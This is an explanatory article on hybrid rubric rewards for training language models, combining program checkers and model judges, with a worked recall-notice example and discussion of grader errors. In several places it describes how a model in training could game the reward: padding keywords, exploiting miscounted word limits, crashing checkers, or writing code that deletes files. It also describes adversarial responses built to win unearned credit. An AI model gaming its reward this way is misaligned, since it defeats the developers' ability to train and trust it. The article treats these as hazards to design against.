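# Hybrid rubric rewards: scoring checkable items with programs and subjective items with model judges

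## What a hybrid rubric reward is

Reinforcement learning is one way to adjust a large language model after it has learned to produce fluent text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward responses more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the grader can be a few lines of code. Nobody has such a program for a letter of apology or medical advice, so a common substitute is a rubric. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, called items, written for one prompt and used to score every response to it.

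Rubrics often mix items that a program can score with items that it cannot. A 120-word limit is a checkable item because a short program, called the checker, can count the words and return 1 or 0. An apologetic tone is a judged item because scoring it requires understanding language, so the grader is usually a second language model, called the judge. A hybrid rubric reward uses both graders on the same response and combines their scores into the single number used in training. Deciding which grader scores each item is called routing.

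### How the reward changes the model

Much of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward for a response to a given prompt. GRPO replaces this network by having the model answer the same prompt several times and using the average reward as the prediction.

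A training step begins with a prompt and a group of G responses that the current model samples for it. The grader assigns the rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of response i is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. GRPO assigns each response's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in it. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

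Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. A bonus that every response receives changes nothing, and if all responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on grader errors, reports that such groups are common even with a correct grader. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the differences. Two responses at 0.8 and two at 0.7 get the same advantages as two at 1 and two at 0. Some variants of the algorithm skip this division. In every variant, the reward is the only evidence of quality used in the update, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

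### From one check to a rubric

The simplest reward is a single deterministic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A function takes the prompt and the response and returns a fixed reward (10 in that recipe) if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known answer. For code, it can run the program against unit tests. The reward takes little compute and needs no human labels, and for some time researchers widely assumed that it was hard to game.

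RLVR works only when a program can confirm the outcome. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this requirement makes the signal reliable but also confines it to domains such as mathematics and coding. For everything else, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Each preference label combines accuracy, tone, length and anything else the person noticed. The label doesn't show which of these drove the choice, and the reward model may well learn to reward something incidental, such as length.

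A judge needs no such training, because the developer prompts an existing language model to grade the response, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges agree fairly well with people in many settings, but Wolfe lists known biases towards longer answers, towards answers in a certain position in the prompt, and towards the judge's own writing. A vague question leaves more room for these biases than the specific questions in a rubric. With a rubric, the judge decides whether a medical answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, then moves on to the next item, rather than rating the answer as a whole.

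Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote down the basic formula. For a prompt x, a response y and a rubric of k items, with weights w_j and item scores c_j, the reward is the weighted average

r(x, y) = (w_1·c_1(x, y) + … + w_k·c_k(x, y)) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Each c_j is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it does not, though the formula also works with scores in between. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts with different numbers of items, which ranged from roughly seven to twenty in their experiments. A language model wrote these rubrics from reference answers and labelled each item by importance, and the researchers turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. Other work, such as *RubricArmor* (2026), counts all items equally,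 so with pass-or-fail scores the reward is the fraction of items the response satisfies.

RLVR is the special case with one item, a weight of 1, and a program that computes c_1. Gunjal and colleagues had a judge score every item in their rubrics, but the formula also works if a program supplies some of the c_j and a judge supplies the rest.

### Why one grader is not enough

A program can count words correctly every time, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a calm tone. If a program searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "we apologise", a model in training would soon learn to insert them without making the notice any calmer.

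Using only a judge also fails, because language models are surprisingly poor at mechanical checks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, measured both failures on a benchmark of paired responses, where the grader has to pick the one that follows the instruction better. When the worse response broke only mechanical constraints (length, format, keywords), programs alone were correct in 60.6% of cases and a judge alone (the reasoning model QwQ-32B) in 31.5%. When it broke only constraints of style or content, programs were correct in 13.2% of cases and the judge in 48.1%. Using programs for the mechanical constraints and the judge for the others gave 61.3% on the first kind of pair and 48.1% on the second.

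Several of these numbers are below chance, presumably because a grader often gives both responses the same score and a tie counts as a miss. The combination uses the better grader for each type of constraint, but does not improve much on either. Style was hard for the judge to assess, and adding programs did not make it easier. The judge did worst on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues tentatively attribute to language models' trouble with counting.

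Newer judges have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on RewardBench v2, a test of graders, and every judge scored lowest on the section on precise instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 39.7 there and 82.9 on factual accuracy. That section may simply be harder, since the specially trained reward models also did worst on it. But when Weng and colleagues replaced the plain judgment of one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a mixture of rubric scores, checkers and an overall grade, its score on precise instructions rose from 34.4 to 53.8, the largest gain of any section. With the same change, the more recent Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 61.8 to 71.0. The rubric accounts for an unknown part of both gains, so they don't isolate the effect of the checkers, but they do suggest that a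 checker has fewer errors to correct when the judge is stronger.

A miscount in a one-off evaluation adds some noise to the results, but in training any systematic scoring error becomes an incentive, because the model keeps producing whatever earns reward. If a judge passes 140-word notices as 120-word notices, the model can learn to write 140 words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) gives this as the reason for using programs wherever an item allows it. Programs also make systematic errors, such as rejecting "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", so using one replaces the judge's errors with different ones. That is clearly worthwhile for word counts, but less clearly so for many other items.

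Hybrid rewards grew out of work on instruction following. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* combined ordinary instructions with constraints from a fixed list, each with its own checking function, and used PPO to train on these and mathematics problems, about 30,000 prompts in all. It also reported that on grade-school mathematics, adding a preference model's score to the program's result did worse than using the program's result alone. In February 2025, Peng, Qi and colleagues, in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), had a language model write Python checks for the constraints it found in a prompt and added the results to a preference score. They used the sum to choose among finished responses and to build preference pairs, not for online reinforcement learning. Their *VERIF*, in June, used programs and a judge in GRPO training, but the judge gave one verdict on all the non-mechanical constraints together.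 A month later, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) had a judge score every item separately and averaged in a program's result where a program could check the item. It also used the scores to build preference pairs. In 2026, systems began to choose the grader for each item. *Open Rubric System* (2026), from February, adds program-checked constraints to a rubric-based comparison of two responses. In the system that Yu and colleagues published in May for tasks with images, a tag on each item sends it either to a judge, which scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, or to an extractor, a model that pulls a value out of the response for a checker to compare. In October, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gave the judge itself a Python interpreter for mechanical constraints, because judges can fail to verify these even when the rubric names them correctly.

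### The recall notice

A small case makes the moving parts easier to follow. The prompt asks for a product recall notice of at most 120 words. It must give the lot number, 4471, and the refund for three units at $18.50 each, which comes to $55.50. The tone should be calm and apologetic, and the next steps should be clear. That makes five items with equal weights. Checkers score length, lot number and refund as 0 or 1. A judge scores tone and clarity as 0, 0.5 or 1. The model samples a group of four responses:

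| Response | Length (checker) | Lot number (checker) | Refund (checker) | Tone (judge) | Clarity (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All four give the lot number, so that item raises every reward equally and doesn't affect their order. The plain average puts A and B at 0.8 and C and D at 0.7. The group's mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.05, if the sum of squared deviations is divided by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. A and B therefore have an advantage of +1, and C and D have −1. (Dividing by one less than the group size would shrink these to about ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) Training would push the model equally towards A and B.

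That result is odd because B doesn't give the right refund. It loses a full point for this, but makes up for it by scoring half a point higher than A on tone and half a point higher on clarity. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same trade-off in medical consultations, where a model trained on a weighted sum gained points for unrequested advice while missing the decision that mattered. The model covered more of the rubric than before training, but its answers were less appropriate when judged on separate criteria written by physicians.

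The tie also hides a disagreement between the checked and judged items. A and C share first place on the three checked items but come last on the two judged items, where the order is B, D, A, C. If the purpose of a recall notice is to convey facts, A should win despite its flat prose. By the same reasoning, C, which is just as accurate but has no clear next steps, could rank second, ahead of D, whose only failure on the checked items is its length. The table does not show whether D ran to 121 words or 300, or how reliable the judge's half points are, and A's lead over C depends entirely on those half points.

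## Deciding which items a program should score

In the recall notice example, the items were already assigned, with length, lot number and refund going to programs and tone and clarity going to a model judge. A real training set has thousands of prompts, and usually nobody sorts the items by hand. The published systems automate the sorting, but at different points in the pipeline and by different rules.

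### Routing by task or by item

The simplest router sorts whole prompts, sending maths problems to a checker and requests for short stories to a judge. This takes almost no work because the dataset already includes the labels and the answers to the maths problems. It also leaves little room for error, since no model has to interpret individual requirements.

Prompts that contain both kinds of requirement are hard to classify. If the recall notice counts as a writing task, a judge has to count to 120 and check the arithmetic, but if it counts as a checkable task, the reward leaves out tone. Yu and colleagues call such tasks partially verifiable. Their examples are questions about images, where a program can often check the final answer but the steps before it, such as the response's description of the image, need another kind of supervision. They therefore treat verifiability as a property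 of each item rather than of the whole task. This also allows a single training run to include both problems with exact answers and open-ended problems.

A developer can use both programs and model judges without choosing between them for each rubric item. Weng and colleagues cite the technical reports on Kimi K2, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that rubric-guided, model-generated and programmatic rewards matter in large-scale training. But a developer could fit that description by choosing a grader for each type of task, such as unit tests for coding prompts and a rubric judge for essays.

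### Three item-level routers

Peng and colleagues mostly avoid classifying constraints because their pipeline, VerIF, generates them. It starts from 25,000 existing instruction-response pairs. A language model reads each pair and writes constraints, such as ones on style, that the response already meets. Few of these constraints are unrealistic because they come from real responses. Python scripts add length constraints based on the response's length, along with keyword constraints and some format constraints.

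The type of each constraint is therefore known when the pipeline creates it. A second language model writes short Python functions to check length, format and keyword constraints. All other constraints get the tag "LLM", and the judge scores them. The resulting dataset, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

Format constraints can belong on either side of this division. The method description lists them among the constraints for code, but the dataset statistics list them among those for the judge, because a program can't easily verify some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure. A program can easily count bullet points but has more difficulty deciding whether headings form a sensible hierarchy.

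Prompts from real users don't come with type labels, so a model has to classify their constraints. When Peng and colleagues gathered such prompts to train a smaller judge, they had a model extract the constraints and classify each one by whether simple lexical rules could check it. Code checked word counts, paragraph counts and required keywords, while a judge assessed style, tone, genre, structure and the language of the response. A third category was for meaningless constraints.

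In RLR3, the system from Yu and colleagues, the rubric's author chooses whether a program or a model judge scores each item. Several frontier models independently draft a rubric for a question about an image, and a further step merges the drafts, keeping items that most of them contain. Each item has a description, a label (essential or additional), a weight, a reference and a verifier tag. The tag specifies one of six comparison functions, for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, points in an image and bounding boxes (rectangles around objects). If the tag is empty, the judge scores the item.

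The drafting models get only the tags that suit the task. They can choose the text function for a task about reading text in an image, and the box or point function for a task about locating objects. This restores some task-level routing by limiting the choice for each item, and it keeps the models from attaching a checker to an item it can't check.

A correctly tagged item can still be routed incorrectly. In RLR3, the same model serves as extractor and judge, and it has to follow the tag on each item. Before fine-tuning, the model picked the right path and function in only 82.0% of cases. After fine-tuning, it did so every time. A developer who audits only the rubrics would miss these routing errors, because the rubrics are correct.

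Weng and colleagues use two separate branches. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and a judge scores all of it. The other reads the same prompt and looks only for constraints that a program can check. It may extract eleven types: counts of words, paragraphs and sentences, required and forbidden keywords, the response language, opening text, closing text, list format, output format and punctuation rules. Its instructions favour omitting doubtful constraints. For instance, a request to discuss solar power does not make "solar power" a required keyword, and requests to be clear or professional are excluded. If the model finds nothing suitable, it returns an empty result.

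A second step turns the extracted constraints into Python. This step works from a structured list instead of the user's free text, so an instruction hidden in a prompt is less likely to become executable code. The fixed list is partly a security measure, and it also keeps semantic requirements out of the checkers.

The separation also prevents a badly worded rubric item from corrupting a checker. But it allows the same requirement to appear in both branches. The rubric-writing instructions call for items on key constraints and format, so a judge may score the 120-word limit that a checker already scores, which would count the limit twice.

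The recall notice shows how much the choice of router matters. Suppose the prompt states the lot number, the quantity and the unit price, and leaves the total refund for the model to work out. Going by their published rules, the three systems would probably route its items as follows:

| Item | Peng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | program | judge | program |
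| Lot number 4471 | program | extractor and program | program |
| Refund of $55.50 | judge | extractor and program | judge |
| Calm, apologetic tone | judge | judge | judge |
| Clear next steps | judge | judge | judge |

Each system scores two items with a program, but the pair is not the same in every system. RLR3 has no function that counts words, presumably because its designers had image questions in mind, so the judge has to score the word count, which is the easiest item to program. The other two systems don't use reference answers, so their programs have nothing to compare the refund with. The three-to-two split in the original example requires both a word counter and a stored reference value.

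### Extracted values and disguised judgments

An extractor lets a program score items such as the refund, where the number may appear anywhere in the text and be worded in any way. But it also makes it easy to present a model's opinion as a program's result.

In the proper version, the item is a question about which refund amount the notice states, and the stored reference is 55.50. The extractor, a model, only copies the amount from the response, and the checker, a program, tests whether it matches the reference. For response A, the extractor copies 55.50 and the checker returns 1. If response B gives $37.00, the price of two units, the extractor copies 37.00 and the checker returns 0.

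Now suppose the item reads "the notice states the correct refund" and the stored reference is True. The extractor decides whether the refund is correct and outputs True or False, and the checker compares that output with True. The comparison is exact but adds nothing, since the checker will accept $37.00 if the extractor does. The training logs will still list the refund as a program-scored item, so reviewers will trust the score more than they should.

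Under Yu and colleagues' rule, a checker may compare a value that the extractor took from the response, but not a judgment that the extractor made. Their example of a violation is an item with a Boolean target for whether the response correctly places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle.

The choice depends on where the value comes from, regardless of its data type. If the prompt had asked whether customers may keep using the product, a notice could answer "no", and an extractor could properly copy that "no" for comparison because the verdict would come from the response.

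A number can hide a judgment just as a Boolean can. Suppose a notice includes "$18.50 for each of your three units" but never gives the total. An extractor that does the multiplication will report 55.50, and the notice will get credit for a figure it doesn't contain. RLR3 instructs the extractor to return an empty value when the response states none, so the extractor may copy a figure but not calculate one. For the same reason, a model shouldn't be asked to "extract" the word count, which a program can compute directly.

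A quick way to spot a disguised judgment is to ask whether someone could fill in the extractor's field without knowing the right answer. Anyone can copy the refund amount from a notice, but they need to know or calculate the total to say whether the amount is correct. Yu and colleagues build a version of this test into the system by withholding the reference from the extractor.

In one of their cases, the question asked which power plant component uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was the boiler. The response described the process at length and mentioned a "main heat exchange vessel", but said that the exact label depended on the diagram. The extractor found no answer to copy, so the checker gave 0. A judge gave full credit, reasoning that the description matched what a boiler does. That reasoning isn't absurd, but the question asked for the component's name and the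 response avoided giving it.

The rule reduces the model's discretion but doesn't remove it. A notice might mention a unit price, a shipping credit and a total, and the extractor has to work out which of these is the refund. A rubric's author could also follow the rule and still leave the whole item to the model. If the extractor copies the sentence that apologises and the checker only tests that the copy isn't empty, the result depends entirely on what the model counts as an apology. Yu and colleagues limit their expression function to values that are directly present in the response or that the extractor can pull out unambiguously. The effect of this limit depends heavily on how strictly a rubric's author interprets "unambiguously".

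### What wrong routing costs

VerIF's pilot experiment, the test on paired responses in which programs did badly on style and content and the judge on mechanical constraints, also shows what wrong routing costs. Peng and colleagues ran it with a second judge as well, Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason at length before answering as QwQ-32B does. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method got right:

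| Method | Length, format, keywords | Style, content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Using QwQ-32B to judge the mechanical constraints scores about 30 points lower than the combined method on the pairs that test them. Using programs to judge style and content scores about 35 points lower than the combined method on the other pairs. The two gaps are similar in size, but I don't expect them to change in the same way over time.

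The gap on mechanical constraints depends on the judge. Switching from Qwen2.5-72B to QwQ-32B added 12 points on these constraints but only 3 on style and content. A better judge therefore reduces the harm of mistakenly assigning a word limit to a judge, but it doesn't help when a style item is mistakenly assigned to a program, because the judge never scores that item.

The pilot also suggests that the hardest type to route is not the one where misrouting does the most harm. The judge did worst on keywords and length, which are easy to recognise as checkable, and better on format, where it is unclear which items a program can check. All these figures assume that every constraint of a given type goes to the wrong grader, so a router that misplaces one item in twenty would do far less harm.

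### How much a program can score

Reported shares of checkable items range from none to well over half. In VerInstruct, length and keyword constraints make up 22.3% of all constraints. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their grading model, 61.1% of the 58,224 items have a verifier tag, and 85.3% of the questions have at least one such item. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) set out to move suitable items from judges to programs but moved none of the 75 items.

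The VerInstruct figure is probably too low. It leaves out format, and the prompt used to generate the supposedly subjective constraints also called for paragraph counts and specific opening or closing sentences, which a program can check. Weng and colleagues ran their own extraction on about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts and found 8,887 checkable constraints, or 1.78 per prompt. That is roughly 29% of the dataset's average of 6.2 constraints per prompt, though the two pipelines may divide prompts into constraints differently. Paragraph counts and required openings for the whole response made up 40% of the checkable constraints they found.

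RLR3's share is higher in large part because its questions come from collections with known answers, many of them mathematical, so a rubric nearly always has some value to compare. The extractor also raises the share, since a program alone could not find most of these values in free text. The 61.1% therefore includes items that a model helps score. The researchers measured it on a sample balanced by whether responses lost credit, so the share in the main model's training data may differ.

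Han and Kim based their rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chat about supplied facts on guidelines for human raters. For the medical conversations they kept the benchmark's 34 existing categories, and a language model split the other guidelines into 41 smaller items. Such guidelines describe qualities that any response should have, so they rarely contain a number or name specific to one prompt. The same model tried to match each item to one of four programs, which detected repeated phrases, truncated endings, leftover formatting and word overlap with the source. It found no matches. The programs did not include a word counter or an extractor, so the result reflects those four programs and those guidelines more than rubrics in general.

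The study had a further safeguard that was never used. An item that matched a program would have moved to it only if the program agreed with the majority of five judges at least 90% of the time on a development set. For mechanical items, this rule could reject an accurate program because the judges make mistakes. If most of the judges wrongly passed an overlong notice in a fifth of all cases, a perfect word counter would agree with the majority only 80% of the time, and the item would stay with the judges. A small set of human-checked answers would make a better test.

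A developer can also raise the share of items a program can check by rewriting subjective ones. For example, "clear next steps" could become "contains a phone number", which a program can check in one line. But a notice would then pass if it printed a phone number without telling customers what to do with the product.

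## How programs score the checkable items

Most of the work in checking the refund in the recall notice comes before the program compares the two numbers.

Suppose response A contains the sentence "We will refund $55.50 for your three units, which cost $18.50 each." The program must first find the refund amount. A search for dollar amounts returns both 55.50 and 18.50, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the first amount after the word "refund". It then removes the currency symbol or code, commas and trailing zeros, so that "$55.50" and "USD 55.5" become the same number. Finally, it compares the result with the stored reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

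Even if the comparison is perfect, a mistake in an earlier step can produce the wrong score. If the notice had offered "a refund of $18.50 per unit, or $55.50 in total", the rule would have picked the unit price and rejected a correct notice. Maths training avoids much of this problem because the prompt can specify where the answer goes. Yu and colleagues, for instance, test their models with prompts that ask for the final answer in a box at the end of the response. A boxed refund would look odd in a recall notice, so the program has to search ordinary prose for the amount.

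### Ways to compare

Exact match suits names, codes and option letters. The lot number is right only if all four digits are right, so the checker searches for 4471. But a notice that omits the lot number and gives a helpline ending in 555-4471 would wrongly pass, unless the program also looks for the word "lot" nearby.

Numeric tolerance suits measurements and rounded results. The checker accepts any value within a set amount or percentage of the reference. A margin of 1% is reasonable for the speed of a falling object, but for the refund it would allow anything from $54.95 to $56.05. Sums of money should therefore match to the cent.

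Symbolic equivalence checks answers that can be written correctly in many forms. A program that compares strings would reject 2/3 if the reference were 4/6, but RLR3's expression function parses both as mathematics and accepts the answer. One common method subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. RLR3 puts units in the item's description so that they aren't part of the comparison. The description would ask for the refund in dollars, and the reference would hold only the number.

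Counting and format rules need no reference value. The program counts the words or paragraphs and applies the limit from the prompt, or tests whether the response opens with a required phrase. It doesn't have to find a value in the response, since these rules apply to the whole text, but someone has to decide what counts as a word.

If the response is a program, the checker can run it against tests. For a function that calculates refunds, one test might pass in three units at $18.50 and expect 55.50, and another might pass in zero units and expect 0. The score is either the share of tests passed or all-or-nothing. A function that always returns 55.50 would pass the first test, so using too few tests can reward code that doesn't calculate refunds at all. The code also needs a time limit and an isolated environment, because a model in training may well write a program that never stops or that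 deletes files.

Some comparisons return a score between 0 and 1. RLR3's text function measures similarity, which a program can base on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. In a 200-character transcription, one error gives a similarity of 0.995 and ten errors give 0.95, so a careful response and a sloppy one get nearly the same score. A graded score would be a mistake for the lot number. An answer of 4472 would earn 0.75 for having three of the four digits right, but it would send customers to check the wrong batch.

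RLR3 scores boxes drawn around objects in an image by their overlap with the reference boxes, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In one of its sample calls, the reference box runs from (531, 118) to (892, 435) and the response's box from (529, 119) to (890, 433), which gives an overlap of about 0.98. When there are several boxes, the function pairs response boxes with reference boxes to get the highest total overlap, then divides that total by the larger of the two box counts. Adding a second box to the sample response would lower its score to 0.49, so a model can't raise its score by drawing boxes everywhere.

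### When a model finds the value

Search rules fail when the wording varies too much, so RLR3 uses an extractor for this step. The extractor receives only the prompt text, the response, the item's description and the name of the comparison function.

Yu and colleagues call this restriction minimal exposure. They withhold the reference because the extractor might copy it instead of reading the response. For the same reason, the item's description must not contain the answer, so an item can't be worded "the notice gives the refund of $55.50." Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that could see the chart in a question might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

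Minimal exposure gives less protection when the whole task is text. The recall prompt contains the lot number and the quantity and price needed to calculate the refund, so an extractor that receives the prompt can get both answers even when the reference is hidden. The only remaining safeguard is the instruction to copy from the response. A plain string search would be safer for the lot number.

To test these choices, Yu and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary responses and had language models construct 1,000 faulty ones, 250 in each of four categories. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were off topic, some gave a plausible wrong answer, and some were adversarial, written to win credit without containing the right answer. The first column of results shows the percentage of ordinary responses that the system scored correctly. The other columns show the percentage of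 faulty responses to which it wrongly gave credit.

| Setting | Ordinary responses: accuracy | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on exposure | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checker | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Removing the checker makes almost no difference on ordinary responses, where accuracy is slightly higher without it, so a developer who tested only on those would conclude that the checker was useless. The checker helps on faulty responses. Removing it raises false positives from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses with no final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on adversarial ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are modest, and each was measured on only 250 responses with about three items apiece,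 but training would amplify them.

The full system still makes many mistakes, and an exact comparison can't prevent most of them. It offers little protection if a response causes the extractor to pick out the wrong text. For example, a response without a final answer may mention the right value several times while working through the problem. If the extractor picks out that value, the checker will correctly report a match, and the response will get credit for an answer it never gave. On the adversarial responses, items with a checker had a higher false-positive rate than judged items (21.4% against 13.7%), though the two groups contain different items.

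### Checkers that a model writes

A short library of comparison functions can work for thousands of prompts. Constraints such as "mention the brand at least three times" are more varied, so Weng and colleagues have a language model write a small Python function for each constraint on their extracted list. Each function returns True or False and may not use external libraries. The instructions steer the model towards simple counting and text matching.

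The pipeline then runs each new checker on one test prompt and response. If the checker doesn't compile, raises an error or exceeds the time limit, the model rewrites it, up to three times. The pipeline discards any checker that still fails. This trial doesn't test whether the checker's results are correct, so a function that ignored the response and always returned True would pass.

A checker can also crash later, on a response that nobody anticipated. The system then retries it, which may help if the machine was overloaded, but the same code will usually fail again on the same text. If every attempt crashes, the system counts the item as failed.

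The cost of that choice depends on how the reward combines its parts. Weng and colleagues average the rubric score s_r, the checker score s_c and an overall grade s_g from a judge:

R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

The checker score is the share of the prompt's n checkers that return True. If a checker crashes on a response that would have passed, the response's reward drops by 1/(n(2 + α)), where α falls from 1 to 0 over 800 steps of training. With two checkers, one for length and one for the lot number, the loss is 0.17 at the start of training and 0.25 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

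If the checker crashes on one response in a group of 16, only that response is penalised. Weng and colleagues calculate the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and multiplying the difference by 6, so the crash lowers the response's advantage by about 0.94 at the start of training. The model learns to avoid whatever caused the crash, such as an unusual character, even if it doesn't affect the response's quality.

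If the checker crashes on every response, they all lose the same amount and their order stays the same, but the model learns less from that prompt. The effect is greatest when the prompt has no other checker. In that case, if the trial run had caught the problem, the system would have dropped s_c and divided by 1 + α instead of 2 + α. Because s_c stays in the formula, the differences between responses in s_r and s_g count for two-thirds as much at the start of training and half as much at the end. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would cancel this effect, but Weng and colleagues leave that step out.

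Counting a checker crash as a failure is safer than counting it as a pass or skipping the item. If a crash counted as a pass, the model could earn credit by breaking the checker. Skipping the item has a similar flaw, because a notice that was too long could get a higher average score if it crashed the word counter.

### Correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Checkers that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used maths checkers on responses to questions from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its verdicts agreed closely with human judgments. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right at least 98.8% of the time. But the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, accepted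 only 78% to 92% of the correct answers, depending on the dataset. The two that parse mathematical notation accepted 86% to 95%.

One rejected response gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 as the answer to a question about the diagonals of a polygon. The reference answer was the same quantity, written as the number of ways to choose 4 items from n. Another response gave an angle as 45° where the reference was π/4. A human grader would accept both, but the program needs a rule for each kind of equivalence. The problem was much worse in general science, where answers vary more in form, and the three checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model wrote the responses. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

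In the recall notice example, one false negative is enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose response A writes its refund as "fifty-five dollars and fifty cents" and the checker recognises only digits. A's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the group's mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is about 0.07. The advantages are then −1.41 for A, +1.41 for B, and zero for C and D. Training would push the model away from A, which has the right refund, and towards B, the only response with the wrong one.

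Rules without a reference can wrongly pass or fail a response. The compilation prompt from Weng and colleagues includes sample checkers for the model to imitate, so the generated checkers probably share their flaws. The sample word counter counts each run of letters and each Chinese character as a word, but it ignores numbers. It would skip the lot number, prices and helpline number in a recall notice, so a 124-word notice could be counted as 120 words and pass a limit of 120. The sample sentence counter splits the text at every full stop, including the one in "$55.50", so a notice with five sentences and two such prices would count as seven sentences and fail a limit of five.

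Other samples are looser. The check for numbered steps passes if a single line starts with a number and a full stop. The check for English requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "in", and rejects text containing characters from certain other scripts. A German notice that used "in" twice would pass, but an English notice with the manufacturer's name in Chinese would fail. The compilation prompt encourages some of this looseness with its instruction to prefer a weak checker to an overly strict one when a constraint is vague.

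Some of these mistakes are more dangerous in training than others. A model given an English prompt is unlikely to answer in German and be rewarded for it. But training could easily reinforce answers with only one numbered line, since some of the model's ordinary responses will already look like that and they earn the same reward as a full set of steps.

### A second look at rejected answers

Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so Huang and colleagues keep the checker's acceptances and send only the answers it rejects to a language model. If the model marks an answer as equivalent to the reference, the response gets credit. This arrangement, often called a cascade, can correct the checker's false negatives but not its false positives, and the model can add false positives of its own.

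Most of the tests used Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one of the two checkers that parse notation, as the rule. The table shows the results of adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Recall is the percentage of correct answers that the grader accepts, and precision is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct.

| Dataset | Recall, rule alone | Recall, cascade | Precision, rule alone | Precision, cascade |
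|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 95.1 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| DeepscaleR | 93.5 | 96.8 | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| ORZ-Math | 95.3 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 87.7 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.4 |

Adding the small model to the rule raises recall by about 3 points. Huang and colleagues report that precision stays above 98%, but for this model that holds on three of the datasets and not on Skywork-OR1, the hardest for the rule. Used alone, the small model marked only 72% to 78% of correct answers as correct, in part because it generates too much reasoning on easy cases that the rule settles instantly.

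The cascade also helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR and averaged its scores on six maths benchmarks. The model scored 41.0 before this training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone, and 57.3 after training with the cascade. The extra model increased training time by about a quarter, but longer training with the rule alone did not close the gap.

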